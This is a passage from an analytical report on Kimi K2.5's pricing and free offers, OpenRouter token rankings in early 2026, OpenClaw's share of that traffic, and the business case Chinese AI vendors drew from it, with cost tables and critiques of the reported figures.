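K2.5 also tends to give long answers. On seven tests of reasoning and programming, it produced 1.4 to 2 times as many output tokens as Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Moonshot had developed a training method to shorten answers, which cut an earlier Kimi model's output by 25 to 30% with little loss of accuracy.

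### The bill for 50 million tokens

Moonshot charged $0.60 per million tokens of new input, $0.10 for cached input and $3.00 for output. Haimaker, which sells model access, listed the same input and output prices in its March guide, *Kimi K2.5 for OpenClaw* (2026).

The table compares those rates with the American vendors' list prices at the time. The last column shows the cost of the 50 million tokens that the heavy user in TMTPost's report used in one day. It assumes 39.6 million tokens of cached input, 9.9 million of new input and 0.5 million of output. This means 80% of the input is cached, close to the share in the session log described earlier.

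| Model | New input, per million | Cached input, per million | Output, per million | 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | $0.50 | $0.05 | $3.00 | $8.43 |
| Kimi K2.5 | $0.60 | $0.10 | $3.00 | $11.40 |
| GPT-5.2 | $1.75 | $0.175 | $14.00 | $31.26 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | $2.00 | $0.20 | $12.00 | $33.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $3.00 | $0.30 | $15.00 | $49.08 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | $5.00 | $0.50 | $25.00 | $81.80 |

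K2.5 costs $3.96 a day for cached input, $5.94 for new input and $1.50 for output. The same items cost $19.80, $49.50 and $12.50 on Opus 4.5. Over 30 days, K2.5 costs $342 and Opus 4.5 costs $2,454. Opus 4.6, which replaced 4.5 in February, had the same prices.

Anthropic charges 25% extra for new input stored in its five-minute cache. If the user pays this on all new input, the daily Opus bill rises to about $94, just over eight times the K2.5 bill. Without any caching, the daily bills would be $31.20 for K2.5 and $260 for Opus.

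K2.5 tends to write more, but this matters little in comparison, since doubling its output would directly add $1.50 a day. A bigger risk is that it might need more calls to do the same job. K2.5 would cost as much as Opus if it used seven times as many tokens, and as much as GPT-5.2 if it used 2.7 times as many.

On the same assumptions, K2.5 costs an average of 23 cents per million tokens. A light user, at a million tokens a day, would pay about $7 a month, compared with about $49 on Opus. A heavy user could save over $2,000 a month by switching.

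One widely quoted comparison gives a much larger gap, about 64 to 1. In Caixin Global's *OpenClaw Craze Fuels Fresh AI Ambitions, Fears in China* (2026), Yang Fangxian, founder of 53AI, put the cost of two OpenClaw tasks at about 1 yuan (14 cents) with a Chinese model and $9 with an overseas one. The figures appear in Caixin's AI-generated summary of the article, which doesn't name either model.

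If the models were K2.5 and Opus, then at the average prices above, 1 yuan would buy about 600,000 K2.5 tokens and $9 would buy about 5.5 million Opus tokens, so Opus would have used nine times as many tokens on the same tasks. A cheaper Chinese model, failed caching or a long run of retries could also explain part of the difference in cost. The comparison shows only what one user paid, so the factor of seven is a better guide to the difference in price.

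K2.5's successors cost more. In July, Willison (2026) reported that Moonshot was charging $3 and $15 for Kimi K3, five times the K2.5 rates.

### The free offers

OpenClaw released version 2026.1.30 on January 30. The next day, it advertised the release on X with the words "Kimi K2.5 + Kimi Coding: run your claw for free" (quoted in NDTV, 2026). OpenClaw numbers its releases by date, so a report that K2.5 became free in "version 1.30" probably refers to this release.

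According to the release notes, the developers only added K2.5 to the models available through Synthetic, an outside hosting service, and built in a connection to Kimi Coding, Moonshot's service for programmers. The notes don't mention a free allowance, an end date or anyone who would cover the cost. The changes made K2.5 easier to select, but free use still depended on a company willing to serve it at no charge.

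Several companies were:

- Kilo Code, which sells coding tools and hosted OpenClaw installations, offered K2.5 free for a week at its launch, as it announced in *We're Making Kimi K2.5 Free For One Week*. The offer covered use inside Kilo's own coding tool.
- OpenCode, the coding harness mentioned earlier, also had a free version, according to ModelCompare's *Kimi K2.5 Free*.
- The chip maker NVIDIA ran K2.5 on its own servers and let members of its developer programme use it free "for prototyping". MEXC's *NVIDIA Launches GPU-Accelerated Endpoints for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 Model* (2026) dates the announcement to February 4.

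OpenClaw users discussed NVIDIA's offer the most. It came with a key that worked from other programs, and according to a guide by Kilo Code, users could get one by registering and verifying a phone number. NVIDIA paid to serve these requests and, under the published licence, owed Moonshot nothing for them. *How to Use Kimi K-2.5 for Free with OpenClaw?* (Kom, 2026), published on the day of the announcement, describes several ways to connect OpenClaw to K2.5 for free.

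It is less clear when NVIDIA's offer ended. By May 21, NVIDIA's *kimi-k2.5* page listed the model as available for download and through partner companies, which suggests that NVIDIA had stopped serving it. Moonshot withdrew K2.5 from its own platform on August 31, according to its OpenClaw guide.

NDTV also described the free offer as a way to run models on one's own computer. People could do that with K2.5's weights, but Willison's pair of Mac Studios would cost $20,000, which would buy nearly five years of the heavy user's tokens at Moonshot's prices.

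### PinchBench

The standard tests run models in harnesses other than OpenClaw. Kilo Code built PinchBench to test them as OpenClaw agents. Kilo Code's *Claw-some AI Agent Testing* describes 23 tasks, ranging from replying to a greeting to turning a written request into a calendar file. Every model gets the same tasks, and PinchBench records its success rate, speed and cost. Automatic checks and a language model grade the results.

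Kilo sells access to more than 500 models, including K2.5 and its American rivals. It gains if more people run OpenClaw, but it has no obvious reason to favour one model developer over another.

OpenClaw Report (2026), an unofficial site, lists average scores for March of 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 80.1% for K2.5. Each of the 23 tasks is worth 4.3 percentage points, so the difference is about a sixth of one task, which is too small to rank the two models. Nearly every model scored close to zero on generating images, so that task doesn't help separate good models from bad ones. The test environment may have lacked the necessary tool.

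An earlier ranking of 32 models, reported in PaperAgent's *Which LLM Wins the Agent Benchmark?*, put K2.5 third with a success rate of 93.4%, behind Gemini 3 Flash (95.1%) and MiniMax's M2.1 (93.6%) and just ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5 (92.7%). K2.5 scored 13 points higher in this ranking than in the March one, so the tasks, the grading or the way of averaging must have changed, and each ranking is useful only for comparing the models within it.

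PinchBench's speed figures don't reliably show whether K2.5 was faster than Opus 4.6. A later table, Kilo Code's *Best Models for OpenClaw*, gives average times of 1 minute 19 seconds for Kimi K2.6 and almost 245 minutes for Claude Opus 4.8. If K2.6's time covered all 23 tasks, each would have taken under four seconds on average. The two times probably cover different amounts of work, so they aren't useful for choosing a model.

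The models' scores differ more on harder tasks. InternLM, a Chinese research group, runs a 60-task test called WildClawBench in OpenClaw. In a later round, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 64.7% and Kimi K3 scored 54.5%. Running all the tasks cost about $96 with Opus and $40 with K3. Both models are newer than those in the March comparison, so the ten-point gap doesn't apply to K2.5, but it makes it less likely that the near tie on PinchBench would have held on harder tasks.

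### Why OpenClaw users chose it

Claude users had a strong financial reason to leave, especially if their instances ran all day. Tech Wire Asia (2026) cautioned in early February that open models also carry integration, maintenance and security costs. These fall mainly on businesses that run a model themselves, not on OpenClaw users who buy access to K2.5 from Moonshot.

But price alone doesn't explain why they chose K2.5. Gemini 3 Flash was about a quarter cheaper for the same traffic and came first in the early PinchBench ranking, so it looked like the better buy for simple jobs.

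Free access helps to explain the difference. On February 10, six days after NVIDIA began offering K2.5 for free, OpenClaw Newsletter (2026), a community digest, relayed claims on X that the offer had made K2.5 the most-called model on OpenClaw, ahead of Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet.

But the digest doesn't identify the usage chart behind the claim. If it was OpenRouter's page for OpenClaw, requests sent straight to NVIDIA wouldn't have counted, and K2.5's lead there must have come from other users. The chart would also have had a short history, because OpenClaw's developers didn't add the labels that identify its requests to OpenRouter until the releases of January 31 and February 1. Free access probably brought K2.5 many of its first users and much publicity, but nobody has published how many of those users went on to pay for it.

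Users mainly needed a model to be good enough. A free model that mangled its tool calls would have wasted their time, but on everyday tasks most people would have struggled to tell K2.5 from Opus. Opus still did better on demanding programming work in Moonshot's own results, so users doing that work had reason to keep paying for it.

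## February and March 2026: Chinese models pass American ones on OpenRouter

Soon after its release, Kimi K2.5 led OpenRouter's weekly model ranking with about 856 billion tokens, according to Aigazine, ahead of Google's Gemini 3 Flash (796 billion) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (711 billion). In the week of February 9–15, Chinese models as a group passed American ones for the first time. By late March, press reports put their lead at more than three to one, but that ratio covers only the most-used models and overstates their lead on the whole platform.

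### The weekly totals

The table shows token totals, in trillions, that news reports cited from OpenRouter's ranking. The last column shows the traffic of all models on the platform, for the weeks when it is known.

| Week | Chinese models | American models | All models on OpenRouter |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 9–15 | 4.12 | 2.94 | – |
| February 16–22 | 5.16 | 2.7 | about 12.1 |
| March 2–8 | 4.19 | 3.63 | – |
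| March 9–15 | 4.69 | 3.294 | about 16.9 |
| March 16–22 | 7.359 | 2.954 or 3.536 | 20.4 |
| March 23–29 | 9.857 | 3.007 | 22.7 |

The first row comes from 环球网's *“养龙虾”爆火背后*, a Chinese news feature on OpenClaw, and the second from CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster. *Chinese AI Models Surpass US Peers by Global Usage* (Lv, 2026) covers March 9–22, and Li covers the last week. The 16.9 trillion total for March 9–15 is calculated from the next week's total and its reported growth of 20.7%.

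One English translation of a Chinese report on the week of March 2–8 misstates 4.19 trillion tokens as 41.9 trillion. The larger figure is far too high, since all the models on OpenRouter together handled only about 16.9 trillion the following week.

The table has no row for the last week of February, when American models seem to have retaken the lead. Lv calls March 16–22 the third straight week in which Chinese models led, and Li calls the following week the fourth, so both counts put the start of the streak at March 2.

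MiniMax's M2.5 accounts for most of the fall. OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* (2026) listed it at 2.83 trillion tokens for the seven days to about February 22. About three days later, OpenRouter listed it at 2.09 trillion, and CGTN reported about 1.7 trillion on February 28. The table shows those three readings for five models, in billions of tokens.

| Model | About February 22 | About February 25 | February 28 |
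|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 2,830 | 2,090 | about 1,700 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1,100 | 878 | over 600 |
| GLM-5 | 950 | 789 | over 600 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 742 | 774 | about 798 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 838 | 912 | about 997 |

A free offer had inflated M2.5's earlier figure. Gülen (2026), in *Chinese AI models hit 61% market share on OpenRouter*, reported that Kilo Code gave the model away for a week from February 12 and that the coding tool Cline ran a similar promotion. Only the first of the three readings includes any of Kilo's free week, and it includes just the last days.

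K2.5 and GLM-5 also fell sharply. Both were new, and some of the early traffic to a new model comes from people trying it out. DeepSeek's V3.2, which had been on the platform since the previous year, rose slightly.

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 entered the top ten the same week with 448 billion tokens, but it probably took few of them from Chinese models. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that in earlier launches on OpenRouter, new Sonnet models mainly drew users from older Sonnets. Sonnet 4.5 did lose traffic that week.

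OpenClaw's traffic doesn't explain the dip either, because it rose by about 9% between the first two readings. Users of OpenClaw or other tools were switching between models.

M2.5 came first for the month with 4.55 trillion tokens and K2.5 second with 4.02 trillion, according to KrASIA's *MiniMax, Moonshot lead AI usage*, published on February 26. K2.5 had been available all month, while M2.5 got most of its total in about two weeks, partly through the free offers.

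### Which models the totals include

The reports' figures cover only models near the top of the ranking, although the reports present them as the usage of all Chinese or all American models. Lv lists the five Chinese and four American models in the top nine for March 16–22 and gives one sum for each group. Wallstreetcn's *the usage of domestic models has surpassed that of American models* (2026) describes the Chinese total for that week the same way. For the week after the table ends, GMT8 Press' *The number of calls to large AI models in China increased* (2026) attributes its totals to the "listed" models.

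According to Li, the six Chinese models in OpenRouter's top nine used 9.82 trillion tokens during March 23–29, and the American models in the top nine used 2.99 trillion. These figures almost exactly match the same article's national totals, which add up to 12.9 trillion of the platform's 22.7 trillion tokens. Models that neither total includes used the other 9.8 trillion, or 43%.

This lowers the American figure more than the Chinese one. Codesota's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026) counts tokens by vendor instead, over four weeks ending in mid-April. Chinese companies had 52%, while Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA together had 37%. That is a lead of 1.4 to 1, compared with 3.3 to 1 in the totals for March 23–29. OpenAI had about 10% of the tokens, although Lv's top nine includes none of its models. Codesota's count also omits vendors outside each week's nine largest, including Moonshot,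 so the Chinese share may have been slightly higher.

The totals also depend on small choices about what to include. For March 16–22, Lv reports 3.536 trillion tokens for American models, up 7.3% from the week before, while *Chinese AI Models Overtake US in Call Volume for Three Weeks* reports 2.954 trillion, down 10.3%. Both use the same total for the previous week, 3.294 trillion.

The likely cause is that MiMo-V2-Pro, a new model from the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi, was in the ranking twice, as a test version and as the official release. Wallstreetcn merged the two, which leaves room in the top nine for one more American model. The gap between the two American totals is 582 billion tokens, about what a model in that position would use. Whether American usage appeared to rise or fall that week therefore probably depended on whether a reporter counted MiMo-V2-Pro as one model or two.

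The widely quoted Chinese share of 61% also covers only the top ten models. As Gülen explains, Chinese models accounted for 5.3 trillion of the 8.7 trillion tokens that the top ten used in the week to about February 22. The whole platform handled about 12.1 trillion tokens that week, so those Chinese models had 44% of the total. Including Chinese models outside the top ten would raise that share by an unknown amount.

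The listed Chinese models had about the same share of OpenRouter's tokens five weeks later. They accounted for 5.16 trillion of 12.1 trillion tokens in the week of February 16–22 and 9.857 trillion of 22.7 trillion in the week of March 23–29, which is 43% both times, although their share was only 28% in the week of March 9–15. Their tokens and the platform's total both nearly doubled over the period.

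The date when Chinese models overtook American ones across the platform is also uncertain. In the week of March 9–15, Chinese models led by 1.4 trillion tokens among the listed models, while unlisted models used 8.9 trillion. If American models used most of those, they were still ahead. Codesota's vendor count shows a clear Chinese lead, but only for the four weeks it covers.

A better count could use OpenRouter's dataset of the top 50 models for each day, which would capture much more of the traffic than a top nine.

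### OpenClaw reaches first place among apps

OpenClaw wasn't among the top 20 apps in OpenRouter's ranking from about the start of January. Janitor AI, a service for chatting with fictional characters, was first with 50.2 billion tokens. By about February 22, OpenClaw was first with 291 billion, twice as many as Kilo Code in second place. About three days later, it had 316 billion.

These must be daily figures. At 291 billion tokens a week, OpenClaw would have accounted for about 2% of OpenRouter's traffic, and every other estimate is much higher. At 291 billion a day, it used about 2 trillion a week, or 17% of the total.

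The vendor GPTProto Official gives a second-hand estimate for the weeks before that. Its post describes a chart by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, based on data from the research company YipitData, that puts OpenClaw at about 6.7% of OpenRouter's tokens in the week of February 2 and 13% in the week of February 9. The post confuses OpenClaw with Claude Code in places, so it is weak evidence by itself. But it also gives about 180 billion tokens for the week of February 9, and if that is a daily figure, it is consistent with the 291 billion of about February 22.

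The early part of this rise looks steeper than it was. As Willison (2025) explains in *Usage charts for my LLM tool against OpenRouter*, OpenRouter credits tokens to an app only if the app identifies itself by adding short labels to each request. OpenClaw has done so only since the end of January, so the jump in the week of February 2 combines real growth with usage that OpenRouter had not previously credited to it.

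In March, Chinese media reported that OpenClaw had used 9.16 trillion tokens since January, more than any other app. Its users called K2.5 most, followed by StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash and MiniMax's M2.5. The total is plausible, since at 180 billion tokens a day in mid-February and a little over 300 billion by the end of the month, OpenClaw would have reached 9 trillion in the second week of March.

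Its share kept growing through March. Li cites analysts who estimate it peaked at about 20% of tokens, and Claw Times reports 822 billion tokens a day in early April, or 21% of that week's traffic.

OpenClaw didn't need many users to be the largest app. The 316 billion tokens of late February equal a day's use by about 6,300 people like TMTPost's heavy user, at 50 million tokens each, or by 316,000 light users, at a million each.

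### Traffic outside OpenRouter

These shares cover only OpenRouter, so they exclude models used directly through their vendors. OpenRouter notes that its rankings also leave out requests that a user or app keeps private. Models split text into tokens differently, so the same document can count for more tokens on one model than on another.

OpenRouter probably handled less than 2% of the world's tokens. Its traffic was about 3.2 trillion tokens a day in late March, compared with 140 trillion for China alone. *How China overtook the US in AI token usage* (Yang, 2026) gives late-2025 figures of about 14 trillion a day for Google's Gemini models, counting only requests from other companies' software, and 8.6 trillion for OpenAI. OpenRouter's traffic equals 2% of the combined total for China, Google and OpenAI.

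That is an upper limit, because the sum leaves out Anthropic, Microsoft and most consumer use outside China, and the Google and OpenAI figures were already months old. TBPN Digest's *Chinese open-source models dominate OpenRouter charts* (2026) gives 1–2% without a source. It adds that developers who want a closed model often buy it directly from its vendor, so open models make up a larger share of use on OpenRouter than in the market as a whole.

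Yang's comparison also shows that AI use within China is different. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, reported that its Doubao model used more than 120 trillion tokens a day, none of which needed to pass through OpenRouter. Yang attributes much of the growth in Doubao's use to AI-generated video.

WeChat, DingTalk and Feishu are mass-market apps in China, and their operators can run their own models or buy from Chinese clouds instead of going through OpenRouter. Their users can therefore explain the 140 trillion tokens a day, but not a ranking based on OpenRouter's 3 trillion. In Science and Technology Daily's *Token Surge Drives Chinese AI Models' Rise* (2026), however, Luo Jieping, chairman of a Chinese ports company, attributes the Chinese lead partly to these apps' enormous user base.

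American companies account for a good part of the traffic to Chinese models on OpenRouter. Human Progress, quoting CNBC, reports that Chinese models have had more than 30% of American companies' tokens on OpenRouter in every week since February 8, compared with an average of 11% over the previous twelve months. The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter* presents the 30% figure as a share of all OpenRouter traffic. The listed Chinese models had between 28% and 43% of that traffic in the weeks that can be checked. Chris Clark, OpenRouter's chief operating officer, told reporters that American firms use Chinese open-weight models especially heavily for agents.

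OpenRouter's figures also miss some use of Chinese models abroad. In March, users of the American coding tool Cursor noticed that its new model, Composer 2, resembled Moonshot's K2.5, and Cursor acknowledged that it had built on K2.5. Tokens used by Composer 2 in Cursor don't appear under K2.5 in any ranking.

Token volume is an even poorer guide to spending. Codesota multiplied each vendor's tokens by an estimated average price and found that Anthropic had 12% of the tokens but 46% of the spending. The six largest Chinese vendors had 52% of the tokens and 22% of the spending. These estimates depend on list prices, and some of the traffic was free. In the week of March 16–22, for example, the second most-used model was the free version of Step 3.5 Flash.

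### How much of the growth came through OpenClaw

Calculating the exact share of each Chinese model's OpenRouter tokens that came from OpenClaw would require monthly figures for that model's use inside OpenClaw. The app ranking gives only OpenClaw's total across all models, which is enough to set an upper limit.

The shares and daily figures above add up to roughly 5 trillion tokens for OpenClaw in February, up to the 26th. M2.5 and K2.5 together processed 8.57 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in the same period. Even if those two models had handled every OpenClaw request, about 40% of their tokens would have come from elsewhere.

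OpenClaw's 5 trillion tokens exceed K2.5's 4.02 trillion, so the comparison doesn't usefully limit how much of K2.5's traffic could have come from OpenClaw. OpenClaw users also called K2.5 more than any other model, so that share could have been large. The March reports may therefore have been right about Kimi, even if OpenClaw explains much less of the Chinese models' overall rise.

The same method works for the Chinese models as a group. Around the start of January, three Chinese models were in OpenRouter's top ten, with a combined 0.88 trillion tokens a week. The table compares the increase since then with OpenClaw's entire traffic, in trillions of tokens a week. For late February, it uses OpenRouter's own top ten, which gives a slightly higher Chinese total than the press reports. For late March, it uses the analysts' peak share of 20%.

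| | Week to about February 22 | March 23–29 |
|---|---|---|
| Listed Chinese models | 5.62 | 9.86 |
| Increase since the start of January | 4.74 | 8.98 |
| OpenClaw, all models | 2.04 | 4.54 |
| OpenClaw's part of the increase if all its tokens went to Chinese models | 43% | 51% |
| OpenClaw's part if two thirds did | 29% | 34% |

The two-thirds assumption comes from Codesota's *Which models do AI agents actually use?*, which totals the traffic from 30 apps over the 30 days to mid-April. Chinese vendors' models handled 24 of the 35.6 trillion tokens, or 67%. The Chinese share of OpenClaw's traffic may have been higher, since its three most-used models in the March reports were all Chinese.

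OpenClaw therefore accounted for at most about half of the increase, and probably closer to a third. The Chinese totals leave out models below the top nine or ten, so the true increase was larger and OpenClaw's share smaller. Without OpenClaw, some of its users would have sent similar work to the same models through another program, so their tokens aren't extra demand. But the publicity around OpenClaw may have led people to try K2.5 in other tools, and OpenRouter credits those tokens to the other tools.

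Growth across OpenRouter gives a similar result. According to 环球网, average weekly tokens between January 27 and March 9 were 98% higher than in the previous six weeks, and the brokerage Guotou Securities linked the increase to OpenClaw. If OpenClaw had held its late-February share of 17% throughout the later period, it would account for about a third of the increase. Its share was lower at first, so it contributed less than that.

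### Other causes of the rise

Coding tools contributed almost as much as OpenClaw did. Between the start of January and about February 25, daily traffic rose from 46 to 180 billion tokens for Kilo Code, from 28 to 83 billion for BLACKBOXAI, and from 19 to 55 billion for Cline. Together, the three added about 225 billion tokens a day, while OpenClaw added at most 316 billion. These tools are also agents, and they resend long contexts for the same reasons OpenClaw does.

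New models explain much of the timing. The listed Chinese total rose by 5.2 trillion tokens between the weeks of March 9–15 and March 23–29. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro first topped the ranking between those weeks, and it accounted for 3.96 trillion tokens in the later one, equal to about three quarters of the increase. Some of those tokens replaced use of Xiaomi's own test version or of other Chinese models, so the model's net contribution was smaller.

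The top models on OpenRouter changed often well before OpenClaw. Demirer and colleagues found that a leading model usually kept first place for only a few months, and that the top ten models of late 2025 had held 20% of the market four months earlier. Tunguz describes the same turnover among open models in 2026, as launches from Xiaomi, Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek shifted market share.

The causes overlap because OpenClaw users also switch to new models and take up free offers. When someone uses OpenClaw with MiMo-V2-Pro in the model's launch week, the same tokens count towards the growth of both.

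Low prices helped, but they can't explain why the change came in February. Demirer and colleagues found that open models already cost about 90% less than closed ones of similar ability in 2025, yet their share of OpenRouter's tokens stayed below 30%. From day to day, a provider that cut its price by 10% gained only slightly more than 10% in tokens. The saving matters more to customers whose agents use millions of tokens a day. By February, OpenRouter had many more such customers, as well as newer Chinese models to offer them.

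## March 2026: the case for Chinese vendors and what they earned

In March 2026, Chinese journalists and stockbrokers used OpenRouter's figures to argue that agents would multiply the demand for tokens, and that Chinese companies would sell most of them because their models were cheap. Those companies' revenue rose steeply during 2026. But all the OpenClaw traffic that the March reports counted on OpenRouter was worth only a few million dollars at Kimi K2.5's prices, and the companies' revenue kept growing after interest in OpenClaw had collapsed.

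### The argument in the press and from brokers

The main articles appeared within two weeks. On March 7, Frank's *OpenClaw, a crayfish-themed platform, has enriched model companies and cloud vendors* (2026), written for the news site PANews, called OpenClaw a "token burner" and named model companies as its most direct beneficiaries. Two days later, Caixin's *Chinese Tech Giants Offer Free OpenClaw Installations to Boost Cloud Services* (2026) described how Tencent and ByteDance were using OpenClaw to win cloud customers. The same day, China Innovation Watch's *OpenClaw’s China frenzy* (2026) reported TMTPost's usage figures in English. 环球网 published its feature on March 13, and Caixin Global published a longer one on March 20.

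It is unclear who first said that an instance makes hundreds or thousands of full-context calls a day. Neither 环球网's feature nor Frank's article says so. The closest thing to a source is TMTPost, which put a single active session at more than 200,000 tokens. At that size, its heavy user's 50 million tokens a day would be about 250 calls, which supports "hundreds" but not "thousands".

The business case starts with OpenClaw's heavy token use. 环球网 quotes NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as expecting agents to raise token use by up to 1,000 times. Everbright Securities described a loop in which OpenClaw creates demand that consumes tokens, and cloud companies buy more AI chips to keep up.

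OpenClaw alone was too small to drive that loop in March, when Tencent's cloud division had just over 100,000 OpenClaw users. At a million tokens each per day, they would have used about 100 billion, less than 0.1% of the 140 trillion that China was processing daily. Even if all of them had been heavy users at 50 million each, the total would have been under 4%. Everbright's argument fits agents in general better than it fits OpenClaw.

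People who pay for so many tokens choose a model by price. Yang Fangxian of 53AI told Caixin Global that low prices matter most in work that takes a lot of trial and error, because the user also pays for the failed attempts. Forrester's *OpenClaw Is Dead — Long Live OpenClaw* reports that the cost of an OpenClaw assistant fell about 20-fold when an analyst switched it from Anthropic's models to Kimi K2.5 through OpenRouter. List prices differ only sevenfold, so something else about the set-up probably changed too, such as how much of the input came from the cache.

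However, the analyst moved only the lightweight assistant and kept a Claude subscription for serious coding. This fits the third step in the argument, that Chinese models are good enough for most of what agents do. Guotou Securities attributed the Chinese lead on OpenRouter to the models' ability and their very low price relative to it.

Caitong Securities also argued that distance wouldn't matter, because an agent that sorts mail overnight can tolerate a delay of a second or two that someone chatting with a model would notice. A data centre in China can therefore serve a customer in California, and Caitong expected Chinese companies to sell more and more tokens abroad. An essay that the crypto exchange MEXC reposted in late February described this trade as a way to export electricity, since foreign customers pay for what the power produces even though it never leaves the Chinese grid.

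This last step holds only if the model runs in China and its developer gets paid. OpenRouter's rankings also count tokens from outside hosts, so company accounts are a better test of the export argument.

### The installation campaign

At the campaign's best-known event, on March 6, engineers from Tencent's cloud division installed OpenClaw for free outside the company's headquarters in Shenzhen. Nearly 1,000 people queued, including students, retirees and office workers, according to *‘Raise a lobster’* (Gordon, 2026). Some had flown in from Hangzhou the night before. People also lined up at Baidu's headquarters in Beijing on March 11.

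Tencent offered OpenClaw as a free cloud app but charged for the servers and model calls customers used, according to company documentation quoted by China Innovation Watch. Within weeks, Tencent, Alibaba, JD.com, ByteDance and Baidu were offering one-click deployment, which sets up OpenClaw on a rented server without command-line work. Alibaba also sold a flat-rate plan that covered the model calls.

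ByteDance's workplace app Lark released an official plug-in for OpenClaw and raised the limit on free calls to its own software from 10,000 to a million. In *China is Devouring OpenClaw Raw*, weijinresearch called this the start of a new subsidy war.

The direct income from renting out servers was small for companies of this size. If each of Tencent's 100,000 users paid 50 to 200 yuan a month, the price the blogger Yuan Guoxing gave for an entry-level server, Tencent took in 5 to 20 million yuan a month, or at most 240 million a year. Its capital spending in 2025 was 79 billion yuan. The campaign made more sense as a way to sign up customers who might later buy other services.

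Vendors also released their own products based on OpenClaw or modelled on it:

| Company | Product | What it offered |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | Kimi Claw | Moonshot's own "claw" assistant |
| MiniMax | MaxClaw | MiniMax's own "claw" assistant |
| Tencent | QClaw | Control of OpenClaw from WeChat chats |
| Tencent | WorkBuddy | A desktop assistant for office work |
| Alibaba | JVS Claw | A phone app that installs and runs OpenClaw |
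| Baidu | DuClaw | OpenClaw in a web browser, with nothing to install |
| Xiaomi | miclaw | An agent built into the phone, using Xiaomi's MiMo model |

OpenClaw users can switch models easily, which gave model companies a good reason to make their own versions of the assistant. A company that runs the assistant itself can choose the default model and charge users directly.

Independent installers did well for a while. They charged 100 to 500 yuan for a remote installation, and the top-selling shop on the Taobao marketplace had more than 1,000 orders, according to China Innovation Watch. At Yuan's token prices, a 500-yuan installation cost as much as six months or more of light use.

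Beijing warned government agencies and state-owned companies against installing OpenClaw on work devices. Meanwhile, Shenzhen's Longgang district offered grants of up to 10 million yuan for one-person companies, and Wuxi offered up to 5 million yuan for OpenClaw projects.

### Demand pushed by sellers

Frank argued that the boom was fragile because suppliers' commercial interests had created much of it. He compared OpenClaw to PHS, a cheap wireless phone service that reached China in 1998. China Telecom had no mobile licence, so it promoted PHS, which worked as an extension of its fixed-line network. Coverage was poor and calls often failed, but the monthly fee was low and incoming calls were free. PHS peaked at 93.4 million users in October 2006. It then lost its price advantage as mobile charges fell and 3G phones arrived, and operators shut down the remaining base stations in 2014.

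Frank thought that cloud companies promoted OpenClaw because it helped them sell servers and tokens immediately, and that they would drop it once phones and operating systems had good agents built in. He also found the program hard to use. He spent half a day installing skills and connecting chat apps, after which his assistant could check the weather and record appointments. Other users had spent over $250 on model calls during set-up alone without getting anything useful from it.

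The timing counts against the view that supply alone drove the Chinese models' rise, because they had passed American models on OpenRouter about three weeks before Tencent's event. The people in the queue were also mostly potential customers of Chinese clouds, whose traffic doesn't pass through OpenRouter. But sellers also contributed to the February figures, because NVIDIA, Kilo Code and Cline were giving away Chinese models that month. Frank's objection is strongest for the cloud business inside China.

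Many new users soon had second thoughts. By March 13, a hashtag about the first "lobster raisers" uninstalling OpenClaw was trending on Chinese social media. Engineers who had charged to install the program began charging to remove it. 环球网 reported that a moderate user of agents spent tens of yuan a day on tokens. Yuan, quoted by Global Voices, estimated that serious work cost tens to hundreds of yuan a day even with a cheap model. A Baidu engineer told 环球网 that most people were still only installing the program and trying it out.

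Nobody has published how many people uninstalled OpenClaw. The effect on revenue also depends on who left. Someone who gave up after one evening had bought few tokens, so losing thousands of these users could cost a vendor less than losing a handful of programmers who ran agents all day.

The newsletter Overnight AI published a harsher critique, which ClawdBytes summarized. The essay compared OpenClaw to a painkiller that hid a serious illness. Chinese AI companies had spent billions on research and infrastructure, their chatbots had over 100 million weekly users who paid nothing, and their business customers brought in roughly one thirtieth of what Anthropic and OpenAI earned. The essay predicted that OpenClaw would increase token sales during each marketing campaign, but that the growth would disappear when the campaign ended.

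A source at Moonshot told Caixin Global that the OpenClaw boom had sharply increased its subscriber numbers. weijinresearch concluded that selling tokens together with installation had proved viable, at least for now. It cited a report that Kimi's income since the Spring Festival had exceeded its total for the previous year.

Catherine Thorbecke, a Bloomberg columnist writing in the Taipei Times, expected the consumer craze to fade but thought it would still help the industry. After months of price wars, the craze had given model companies a reason to charge more. It also exposed their models to messy real tasks. In the long run, she expected business customers to matter more than hobbyists.

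Frank's own analogy allows for that outcome. People who gave up their PHS handsets still made calls, and he expected people to keep using agents after they stopped using OpenClaw. A company that sells model access can keep a customer who switches agents if the new agent uses its models. Token sales could therefore continue to grow even if people abandoned OpenClaw as they did PHS.

### What OpenClaw's tokens were worth

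The 9.16 trillion tokens that the March reports gave for OpenClaw on OpenRouter would have cost only $2.1 million at K2.5's average price of 23 cents per million. That price assumes that 80% of the input is cached. Without caching, the total would have been $5.7 million. Users who called Claude paid much more per token, and users of free models paid nothing.

The same calculation gives an upper limit on what Moonshot could have earned through OpenRouter. K2.5 processed 4.02 trillion tokens there in February, up to the 26th. At its list prices, those tokens would cost about $0.9 million with caching and $2.5 million without. Moonshot would have received that much only if every customer had paid and no outside host had taken any of the traffic. OpenClaw's share of the traffic is unknown.

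These sums leave out OpenClaw users who bought access directly from Moonshot, by the token or by subscription. Those users may well have been worth more to the company than the OpenRouter traffic, but Moonshot hasn't published how many there were.

### Moonshot's 20 days

The most widely repeated evidence of commercial success was a claim that Moonshot had earned more in 20 days than in all of 2025. The earliest known report of it is *Income in the past 20 days exceeds the full year* (2026), dated February 23. Its unnamed reporter cites several unnamed sources and attributes the reported income to growth in paying users and API calls (requests that customers' software sends to the model), particularly from abroad. The next day, TechNode's *Kimi's Moonshot AI sees revenue surge* (2026) repeated the claim in English and credited the Chinese outlet Tech Web.

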